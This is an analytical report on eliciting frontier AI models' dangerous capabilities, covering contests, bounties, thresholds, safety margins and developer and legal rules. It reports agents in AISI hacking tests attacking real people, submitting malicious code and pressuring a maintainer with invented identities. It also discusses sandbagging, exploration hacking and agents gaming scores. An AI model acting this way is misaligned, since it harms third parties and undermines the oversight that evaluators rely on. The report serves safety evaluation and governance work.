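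The value of this head start depends on how hard the method was to find. If nine teams out of 100 found it independently, outsiders will probably find it too, and keeping it secret gains little. If only one team did, publishing it could give attackers something they would not have found for a long time. But such rare finds are also the main reason to pay for a crowd.

A sponsor can publish the score but give the scaffold only to the developer and trusted evaluators, releasing the code later or not at all. This works best for a closed model, because the developer can still change the safeguards, while nobody can recall open weights. But secrecy rules out the independent checks that DARPA's source-code rule made possible.

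### When agents leave the test

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests attacked real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

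Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive people. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to a faulty prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But some agents did so even with correct instructions. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. Treating them as separate attempts when estimating a success rate would overstate the evidence they provide.

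Similar incidents occurred elsewhere that summer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes them mainly to models believing that they were in a simulation. That may not be the whole explanation, and clearer labels may not solve the problem. When AISI later replayed its own scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Its staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests.

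*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government issued in November, advises testers to limit agents' permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI plans to assess outside testers' requests for internet access, according to CyberScoop.

Such rules are hard to apply to an open contest, where strangers run agents on their own computers. The organiser can't see when an agent leaves the contest and can't stop it, and the agent's owner may be asleep. Public models keep their filters, so each run is probably less risky than one of AISI's. But a contest may involve thousands of runs, and a prize gives entrants a reason to leave a persistent agent running.

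It is safer for entrants to submit their agents and for the organiser to run them in a closed, monitored environment. DARPA did something close to this, but the organiser then has to pay for the runs. The 2025 NeuroGrid contest had 156 AI teams and 36 challenges. At AISI's average of $10 for a long run, one attempt per team at each challenge would cost about $56,000, more than the $50,000 in credits the contest gave as prizes. Machines and people to watch the agents would add to that.

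### Who enters and what they reveal

A contest also depends on skilled people being willing to enter and show their best work. The startups that Palisade invited did not enter, and a team that does enter can still hold back. If only rank matters, a team with a comfortable lead gains nothing by raising its score. Paying for each additional task solved would give it a reason to continue.

Some entrants may try to game the scoring system instead of doing the task. Hidden tasks catch some of this, and careful reading of the transcripts catches more, but reading takes time. In 2025 Palisade asked the public for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., *Misalignment Bounty*, 2025). If each submission took two hours to review, the organisers spent about 66 hours per winner.

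The sponsor's motives also matter, because a developer that would prefer a low score can offer a small prize. If few people enter and nobody does well, outsiders can't tell whether the model was weak or the prize was too small.

### Between an open crowd and an in-house team

Several arrangements give outsiders more access than a public contest does, or give the sponsor more control over the participants. The known costs vary greatly.

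| Arrangement | Access to the model | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open contest | public product | $7,500 in prizes (Palisade, March 2025) |
| Vetted crowd | public product, under a secrecy agreement | up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (OpenAI, July 2026) |
| Government bounty | the institute runs the scaffolds it buys | £3,000 to £15,000 per successful test task |
| Government institute | unreleased models with filters off, if developers agree | £360 million (UK); about $10 million in 2026 (US) |

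Vetting participants makes hazardous tasks possible and gives a developer some reason to offer deeper access, but it also shrinks the crowd. In the earlier bell-curve example, going from 100 independent teams to ten lowers the expected best score by about 10 points. Access to a helpful-only model or to fine-tuning would have to raise the best score by more than that to outweigh the loss. It easily could on tasks that the public product refuses outright. If vetted teams get only the public product, as in OpenAI's biological bounties, the sponsor gains secrecy, but the teams have no more access than the public.

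In late 2024, AISI offered to pay outsiders for new tests of autonomous AI systems and for scaffolds that raised performance. According to AISI's *evals bounty*, applicants first submitted an idea. Those whose idea for a test reached the second stage received £2,000 for computing and built the test with AISI's feedback. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful test. At that rate, Alias Robotics would have earned £50,000 to £100,000 for the 500 hours it spent on its agent, but Palisade's contest paid it $750.

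AISI extended the deadline because more people were interested than it expected. This suggests that skilled outsiders will come forward if the pay is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the scaffolds they offered got more out of any model than AISI's own did.

The plan to buy or license scaffolds could also get around the problem of access. Outsiders can develop a scaffold with a public model and harmless tasks. The institute can then run it on dangerous tasks, using an unreleased model with its filters off, without showing the outsiders the model or the results. The institute's staff would still have to adapt the scaffold, because one that suits the public model may work poorly with the unreleased one.

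The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives funding figures for the British and American government institutes. The British total is apparently not an annual budget, so the two aren't directly comparable. The money pays for much more than elicitation, but thorough elicitation is becoming costly. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

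In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, an evaluation organisation, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, including METR, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

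Insiders can see things that no crowd will. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, for instance, drew on examples that the public version left out. But six people from one organisation share habits and blind spots, much as an in-house team does, and like AISI they need the company's consent. They would be well placed to run scaffolds that a crowd developed, and to do the fine-tuning that a crowd can't.

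**AI agents that improve scaffolds.** An AI agent can also search for a better scaffold by changing the code, testing the result and keeping what works. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, raised its score on a set of software tasks from 20 to 50 percent without retraining the underlying models, which are now obsolete. Such a search can try far more variants than a human team can. But it requires a score that a program can calculate, and the agent will exploit flaws in the scoring at least as readily as contestants do. The agents need the same containment as those in AISI's tests.

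Automated search can improve only on behaviour that sometimes occurs. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Developers already use this method to bring out dangerous abilities before releasing a model. The researchers trained models to avoid good answers on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models then produced good answers so rarely that reinforcement learning had little to strengthen, and their scores stayed low. A search over scaffolds that keeps the best of many attempts could fail in the same way.

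Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back in this way when they have enough information about their training, though their tendency to act on such a plan was weaker. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could detect those deliberately trained to hold back, and fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their hidden abilities.

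## Setting danger thresholds when the upper limit is uncertain

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has promised to strengthen safeguards or delay a release. Any elicitation method may produce a score that is too low, so when a model scores below the threshold, the developer's decision depends mostly on how large the undiscovered part of the elicitation gap could be. The undiscovered part makes no difference if the score is already above the threshold.

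### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

One sound demonstration can be enough to show that a model has an ability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a reproduced success on a test with a false-positive rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about $1/\varepsilon$. With a false-positive rate of 2 percent, even odds become 50 to 1.

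The weight of a failure depends on how good the testers are. Let $q_1$ be their chance of success with a model that has the ability, and $q_0$ their chance of an apparent success with one that lacks it. A failure multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

In one of Kaur's examples, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, so a single failure cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If $q_1$ were only 0.05 and there were no false positives, a failure would cut them by 5 percent. Nobody knows $q_1$ for an ability that hasn't been seen yet. Evaluators could estimate it by giving the testers models with a deliberately hidden ability, as in the sandbagging experiments, but the estimate would hold only for abilities hidden in a similar way.

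Tests that find no harmful answers are strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a model produces harmful output in either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of cases. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If both rates were a thousand times smaller, the same result would shift the odds by only about 0.3 percent. A dangerous ability that only one approach in 100,000 brings out is more like the second case.

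To rule out an ability, a developer therefore needs an argument about everything the testers did not try. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for hacking. The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, starting with the easiest, and chooses proxy tasks for them. It then works out what score would correspond to a useful level of help, and tests the model in several setups. The argument also needs the claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model, either through too little effort or because the model was sandbagging. The template assumes that these are the only two ways a model can be under-elicited.

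According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model with "High" hacking ability should pass three tests, so a model that fails any of them is not High. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, passed all three. This didn't prove that the model was High, because the tests have no active defenders, but OpenAI could no longer rule that out and applied stronger safeguards.

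OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below the danger threshold because it did not perform consistently enough. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, the two models scored 87 and 90 percent, a difference of about three runs in 102. Judging by that test alone, slightly better elicitation might have reversed the earlier decision.

### A margin between the score and the threshold

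A simple rule is to act when

$$S + g + d \geq T$$

Here $S$ is the best measured score and $T$ is the threshold on the same scale. The allowance $g$ covers existing elicitation methods that the evaluators did not try, and $d$ covers better tools that may appear before the next test.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 35 on a scale where the threshold is 50. In past cases, other people's existing methods added 5 to 15 points ($g$), and new tools added another 5 to 10 ($d$) before the next test. Adding $g + d$, which is between 10 and 25, to the model's score gives a total between 45 and 60. The threshold falls inside that range, so the rule doesn't settle the decision.

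The developer then has to consider the odds and the costs. If every value of $g$ and $d$ in its range is equally likely and the two are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that the total reaches 50. Acting makes sense if the safeguards cost less than 75 percent of the harm they would prevent in a model that really does cross the threshold. The same calculation gives the lowest score at which the developer should act:

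| Cost of safeguards, as a share of the harm they would prevent | Act from a score of |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 50% | 32.5 |
| 90% | 37 |

At a score of 35, only a developer in the last row would wait. Safeguards that a developer can later remove are less burdensome than permanent ones, which favours acting early. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it was sure the model needed, and reserved the right to remove them if further study showed they were unnecessary.

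Goemans and colleagues suggest a more conservative threshold to account for methods that evaluators can't see. In the example, a threshold of 25 with no allowances would match the most cautious version of the rule. But a fixed margin rewards weak elicitation, because a developer that tries less hard gets a lower score and faces the same threshold. To avoid this, $g$ has to be larger for evaluators who did less elicitation.

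METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, left a margin between the model's measured ability and the level METR considered dangerous. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, at a 50 percent success rate. It then extrapolated the past growth in OpenAI models' time horizons six months ahead and took the top of the plausible range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even a model with a 20-hour time horizon would be unable to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down.

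METR allowed for 2.3 doublings of the time horizon and had room for 2.9. This allowance was for new models. METR checked separately whether it had under-elicited the current one by trying two other scaffolds, which did worse than its own. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and the same correction would raise the worst case to about 17 hours, still under 20. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

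A margin also requires tests that work near the threshold. METR estimated the longest horizon its tasks could measure by combining the best result by any agent on each task. The combined agent reached about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considers both figures biased upward. Its tests might not have detected a model's 20-hour horizon.

### How a contest could narrow the range

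A contest on the same model and tasks could settle the invented example. Any improvement the entrants find then belongs in $S$, and evaluators must not also count it in $g$. In the table, $S$ is the winner's score in a rerun on fresh tasks, and the remaining $g$ depends on whether entrants were still finding new methods when the contest ended.

| Situation | $S$ | $g$ | $d$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
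| Before the contest | 35 | 5 to 15 | 5 to 10 | 45 to 60 |
| Small gain, few new methods at the end | 37 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 10 | 42 to 49 |
| Moderate gain, some new methods | 40 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 46 to 55 |
| Large gain, many new methods | 44 | 1 to 6 | 5 to 10 | 50 to 60 |

With the large gain, the evaluators can conclude that the model reaches the danger threshold, because even the lowest total does. With the small gain, they can conclude that it falls below the threshold only if they trust the contest more than the past record, in which $g$ was never below 5. They would need good reason to think the entrants were as skilled and varied as the people behind that record. With the moderate gain, the decision remains open.

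The gain measured for one kind of danger can't simply be applied to another. AISI found that more tokens raise scores a lot where a model can check its own work, but very little on medical conversations. Even software and hacking tasks can differ. METR saw only modest gains above 5 million tokens per software task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a Lyptus Research study in which GPT-5.3-Codex reached a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks, and 10.5 hours after the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The original budget was 2 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The rise is almost two doublings, though part of it may be luck because only the failed tasks got another chance.

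For a biological threshold, a hacking contest is useful mainly as a source of scaffolds that evaluators can try on their own biological tasks.

### Whose elicitation should count

The right value of $g$ also depends on who might misuse the model. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology by how much a model could help a novice, and Anthropic defines a similar threshold by how much a model could help people with basic scientific or technical training. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the attacker is unsophisticated but ask for state-of-the-art elicitation when the attacker is skilled.

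| Possible attacker | What they can add to the model | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | commercial agents and published scaffolds | trials with novices, using current agents |
| Skilled criminal group | its own scaffold and a large token budget | contests and in-house teams with similar budgets |
| State | fine-tuning on secret data, perhaps stolen weights | tests with fine-tuning and without refusals |
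| Everyone over the model's lifetime | all of these, and methods nobody has invented yet | past records of how much later users gained |

The rows overlap, because a novice can download a scaffold that took an expert months to write. Unlike the expert, though, the novice can't fix or adapt it when it fails. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes data from the 2025 NeuroGrid contest, where using AI agents was associated with much higher output among experienced teams and weaker results among less skilled ones. Teams chose whether to use agents, so other differences between them may explain part of this.

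Skilled attackers already do their own elicitation. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* recounts a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, in which attackers turned its coding agent, Claude Code, into a semi-autonomous hacking agent. Anthropic noticed that the attackers used no more techniques than a medium-risk group would, but their scaffold made them dangerous. Attackers can also combine models. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* suggests using a cheap open model for broad analysis and a stronger one for the difficult steps. Tests of either model alone would not show what the two can do together.

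The upper limit on what an attacker could do with a model is hardest to estimate when the attacker is a state. States may have private collections of software flaws to train a model on, and outsiders can't know how good their methods are. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can judge misuse risk only if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, which is plausible for amateurs but doubtful for states. They add that a state may have little use for a model weaker than its own experts, unless the model lets it automate attacks on a large scale.

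A developer can apply the rule separately to each group, with a different $g$ and $T$. The threshold for novices may need to be lower in absolute terms, because there are many of them and most couldn't cause serious harm without help.

### Two RAND studies of the same hacking tasks

Two 2026 studies from RAND, an American policy research institute, show how quickly an estimate for novices can go out of date. AISI commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which was a human uplift study. Such studies measure how AI changes people's performance relative to the status quo, typically in a randomised trial (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave half of 157 participants access to AI and compared the two halves on three complete attack chains.

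AI generally had no statistically significant effect on completing a whole chain across the skill groups. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them carry out the attack. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of those who did needed three or more follow-up messages.

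In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people in the first study had eight hours and mostly failed. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

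| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form | chatbot advising a person | agent running commands itself |
| Who used it | recruited novices and technical people | the researchers |
| Comparison group | people without AI | none |

The models and the setup both changed, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from elicitation. Running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the same challenges would separate the two effects. The second study also slightly overstates its case, since it recruited no novices and one model used progress that a different model had left on the target system.

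The first study didn't show that the older chatbots were harmless either. With about 78 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference in completion rates could be as large as 16 percentage points, and it would be larger for novices alone. An effect that isn't statistically significant in such a small trial may still matter to someone setting a threshold.

The study's timing was a bigger problem. The trial ended in January 2026, but RAND published the results on 28 May, more than three months after Opus 4.6 became available. A developer relying on those results would have had evidence about a weaker kind of tool than novices could already use. Trials with people are still the most direct evidence of how much novices gain, but evaluators need to run the best current agent on the same tasks before treating a small effect as reassuring.

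### Hosted models and open weights

If a developer hosts a model on its own servers, $d$ only has to cover the time until the next test. The developer can retest the model when better scaffolds appear and restrict it if the score has risen. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex that detect suspicious hacking activity and send high-risk requests to the weaker GPT-5.2.

These controls can fail. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may occur faster than a developer can notice and respond, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable model. Someone may also steal the weights. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a safety argument depends on evaluators having fine-tuning access that attackers lack, it also depends on keeping the weights secure.

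Since nobody can recall published weights, $d$ has to cover the model's whole useful life. In the invented example, new tools add 5 to 10 points before the next test. If each later period adds half as much as the one before, the total over the model's life approaches 10 to 20 points. $S + g + d$ is then between 50 and 70, so even the lowest total reaches the threshold. This gives the developer a reason not to publish the weights, although the same score would leave it undecided about a hosted model.

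Users of open weights can also remove any safeguards, so a developer that is unsure of a model's upper limit has few options between publishing the weights and withholding them. It could first release the model through an interface, let contestants and ordinary users try to improve its performance for some months, and publish the weights only if the gains stay small.

Withholding a model achieves less if others like it are already public. The Lyptus study put GLM-5, an open-weight model, 5.7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. A developer whose model is no better than GLM-5 adds little danger by publishing it. That argument doesn't apply to the first developer to publish a model with a given ability.

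### How gaps in testing delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when tests miss part of what AI systems can do while the systems keep improving. They put danger on a single scale. The function $r(y)$ describes how sensitive the tests are at danger level $y$, and evaluators report the highest level that any test detects. If the true level has risen to $y_t$, the chance that they have not noticed it crossing a threshold $y^*$ is

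$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

This chance shrinks as the tests become more sensitive above the threshold, but greater sensitivity below the threshold doesn't reduce it. If $r$ is constant, the reported level settles at an average of $1/r$ below the true level, and this difference represents an undiscovered gap.

The examples use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. Their results are for a sensitivity of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. In some cases the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, for instance because nobody has paid for harder tests.

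| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Threshold in the range where sensitivity is 0.1 | over 80% | about 1 step |

The average delay excludes crossings that evaluators never detect, so the fourth row has a shorter average delay than the second even though it is much worse overall.

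Poor elicitation would tend to produce the pattern in the last rows, because small token budgets reduce sensitivity most on long, hard tasks, where the threshold is likely to be. Competition could make this worse, because developers under pressure to release quickly may stop investing in new tests just as the old ones become too easy. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing testing money between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators need the first to see the trend towards the threshold and the second to avoid falling further behind.

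The numbers are illustrative. The model allows no false positives and treats danger as one quantity. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. In the paper, $r$ also couldn't be determined for real tests by METR and Apollo Research. Evaluators can use the model to see where better elicitation would help most, but not to calculate how likely they are to miss a real threshold crossing.

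### The case against large margins

Large margins have drawbacks even when the developer turns out to be right about the danger. The monitors on GPT-5.3-Codex can also flag security researchers who are looking for flaws to fix. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the monitors to affect only a very small share of traffic and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. If safeguards delay repairs to vulnerable software, that delay is a drawback of acting early.

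Caution can also add up unnoticed. In the invented example, a developer that assumes the worst value of both $g$ and $d$ acts once the score reaches 25. At that score, the chance that the total reaches 50 is practically zero, because both allowances would have to be at their maximum together. A developer may accept that much caution, but if the people who set $T$, $g$ and $d$ each add a margin without telling the others, nobody has decided how cautious the whole system should be.

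A more basic objection is that an exceptional laboratory result may be weak evidence about real misuse. Attackers face defenders and often need the model to work the first time. METR found that earlier agents could solve hour-long coding problems in its tests yet make disastrous mistakes when running a vending machine. It therefore treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in the real world. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 held that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people.

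That assessment was soon outdated, because later in 2026 models completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on their own, although against an undefended network. The objection still has force, but it is a reason to raise $T$, the test score at which a model becomes dangerous in practice, and not to lower $g$, which is how much higher the score could go. A developer that lowers $g$ because laboratory tests are artificial would be assuming that nobody will find a better scaffold, and the difficulty of real attacks is no evidence for that.

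Evaluators can test the objection by giving a contest's winning agent to novices and having them attack a network with active defenders. If the novices do no better with it than with an ordinary commercial agent, the contest's top score should have little influence on a threshold about novices, though it would still matter for one about skilled groups.

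## What safety policies and laws require of elicitation

A developer can choose a sensible threshold and safety margin and still miss a dangerous ability because it tested the model badly. How hard it must try to elicit the model's abilities depends mainly on its own published policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such voluntary policies were a foundation for the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union. Most of these rules are stricter about what a developer publishes than about how well it elicits a model's abilities.

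### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It doesn't require any particular method of elicitation. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

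Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluators try to get as much out of a model as the attackers in OpenAI's threat models could, using the highest settings and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they also fine-tune the model. OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests as needed. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company plans to routinely run tests that take few resources and to run rigorous "deep dives" less often.

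Under version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), evaluators give a model suitable scaffolding so that the results reflect the systems people will probably build with it. The company also sets alert thresholds to give warning if a model might reach a danger level before the next round of tests.

All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes members' practice and is not binding. Developers often test a model's hacking ability before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. The Forum admits that developers' results are hard to compare because there is no standard elicitation method.

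| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Frontier Model Forum (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of elicitation | "significant effort", no method | best available scaffolds and settings | suitable scaffolding and other aids | aims at the model's maximum |
| Helpful-only model | not specified | negligible refusal rate | not specified | tests before safeguards |
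| Fine-tuning | not specified | if the weights will be public | not specified | one possible technique |
| Assumed attacker | from people with basic training to well-funded teams | depends on the threat model | none named for hacking | mostly people with little skill |
| Allowance for later gains | no figure | treats results as a lower bound, no figure | alert thresholds | no figure |
| Retesting | risk report every 3 to 6 months | when methods or models change | regularly, more often if progress speeds up | at three stages up to release |
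| Outsiders | review some risk reports; bug bounties test safeguards | test models where feasible | may supply extra tests | may test safeguards |

A developer may do more than its policy says. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it runs its hacking tests without the safeguards on its released models, and that this is standard. But a developer can quietly abandon a practice it never promised to follow.

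The policies also differ in which abilities they cover. Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It has none for hacking, so hacking contests, the best-developed kind of elicitation contest, don't bear on any Anthropic threshold. OpenAI has hacking thresholds, and it defines one way to reach the highest, "Critical", by what a "tool-augmented model" can do. Testing a model without tools would therefore not settle whether it had reached that threshold.

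Most of the hacking thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum compares cover models that help people with little skill, which makes weaker elicitation easier to justify. Microsoft's highest level is an exception because it includes helping well-resourced experts attack hardened targets.

### Rules that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for using 1 percent of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between the current model and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both rules, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

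It replaced them with a promise to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The policies in force until early 2026 also called for at least basic fine-tuning and for testing models without safety training. Version 3.4 contains none of these requirements.

Anthropic's doubts about the buffer were reasonable, because Davidson and colleagues' estimates imply that a single new technique could have used it all up. The spending rule was also crude, but an auditor could have checked whether a developer had followed it, and it is much harder to check whether an effort was "significant".

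Specific rules also make failures easier to notice. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such gaps. One round of tests had also finished three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

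Its main reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a much stronger argument against promising to pause unilaterally than against promising careful elicitation, because a developer gives up far less of its lead by eliciting carefully than by pausing.

### What public rules add

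The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Companies can sign a Code of Practice from July 2025 to help show that they comply. The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Its examples include larger computing budgets, better scaffolds and fine-tuning.

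The Code also requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and to test the model with the kinds of tools that users are expected to give it. When signatories set their danger levels, they must include a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta declined. Anthropic therefore still has a duty under the Code to match attackers, though it removed that duty from its own policy. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for the four dangers the Code singles out: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

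California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't set a standard for how well they have to elicit the model. A developer that committed to only a basic test in its framework could comply by running that test and describing it truthfully.

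SB 53 creates an indirect duty, because a developer that promises strong elicitation in its framework can be fined for breaking the promise. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less, and they can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Such records would help elicitation, because another team could start from the same setup and try to improve on it.

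| Rule | Duty to elicit well | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | yes, at least to the level of relevant attackers | detailed reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | only what the developer's framework promises | public framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | much as in California | much as in California |
| US accord of September 2026 | no public standard yet | no public standard yet |

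The last row covers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. If the auditors only check those controls, they could confirm that a company followed its test procedure but not examine whether a better scaffold would have raised the score.

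### What recent reports disclose

A single detail about elicitation can change what a result means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally listed a limit of 1 million tokens for one test. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. A reader who believed the original figure might have expected the model to do better with more tokens, but the correction removes the reason for that expectation.

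Anthropic concludes overall that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. To support that comparison, evaluators need to elicit both models equally well. If they use the same weak scaffold for both, they may still rank the models correctly while underestimating both, but they could get the ranking wrong if the scaffold suits one model better.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, but finds that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. Better elicitation couldn't reverse the first two decisions, though it might show that a model had reached the next level up. The self-improvement decision depends on OpenAI having tried hard enough to elicit that capability, so details of budgets, scaffolds and failed attempts matter most there.

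OpenAI can also act before it has proved that a model has an ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Weak elicitation does less damage when a developer has to rule an ability out, provided the evaluators admit how weak it was.

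Anthropic's risk reports set out a fuller argument than its system cards do. The case on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Anthropic spends nine of the report's 186 pages on this claim and later lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

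*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, describes the report's other two threat models (automated research, and chemical and biological weapons) as less formalised. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for disclosing a lot of information that it did not have to. Readers therefore can't count on getting the same information next time.

### METR's two reviews

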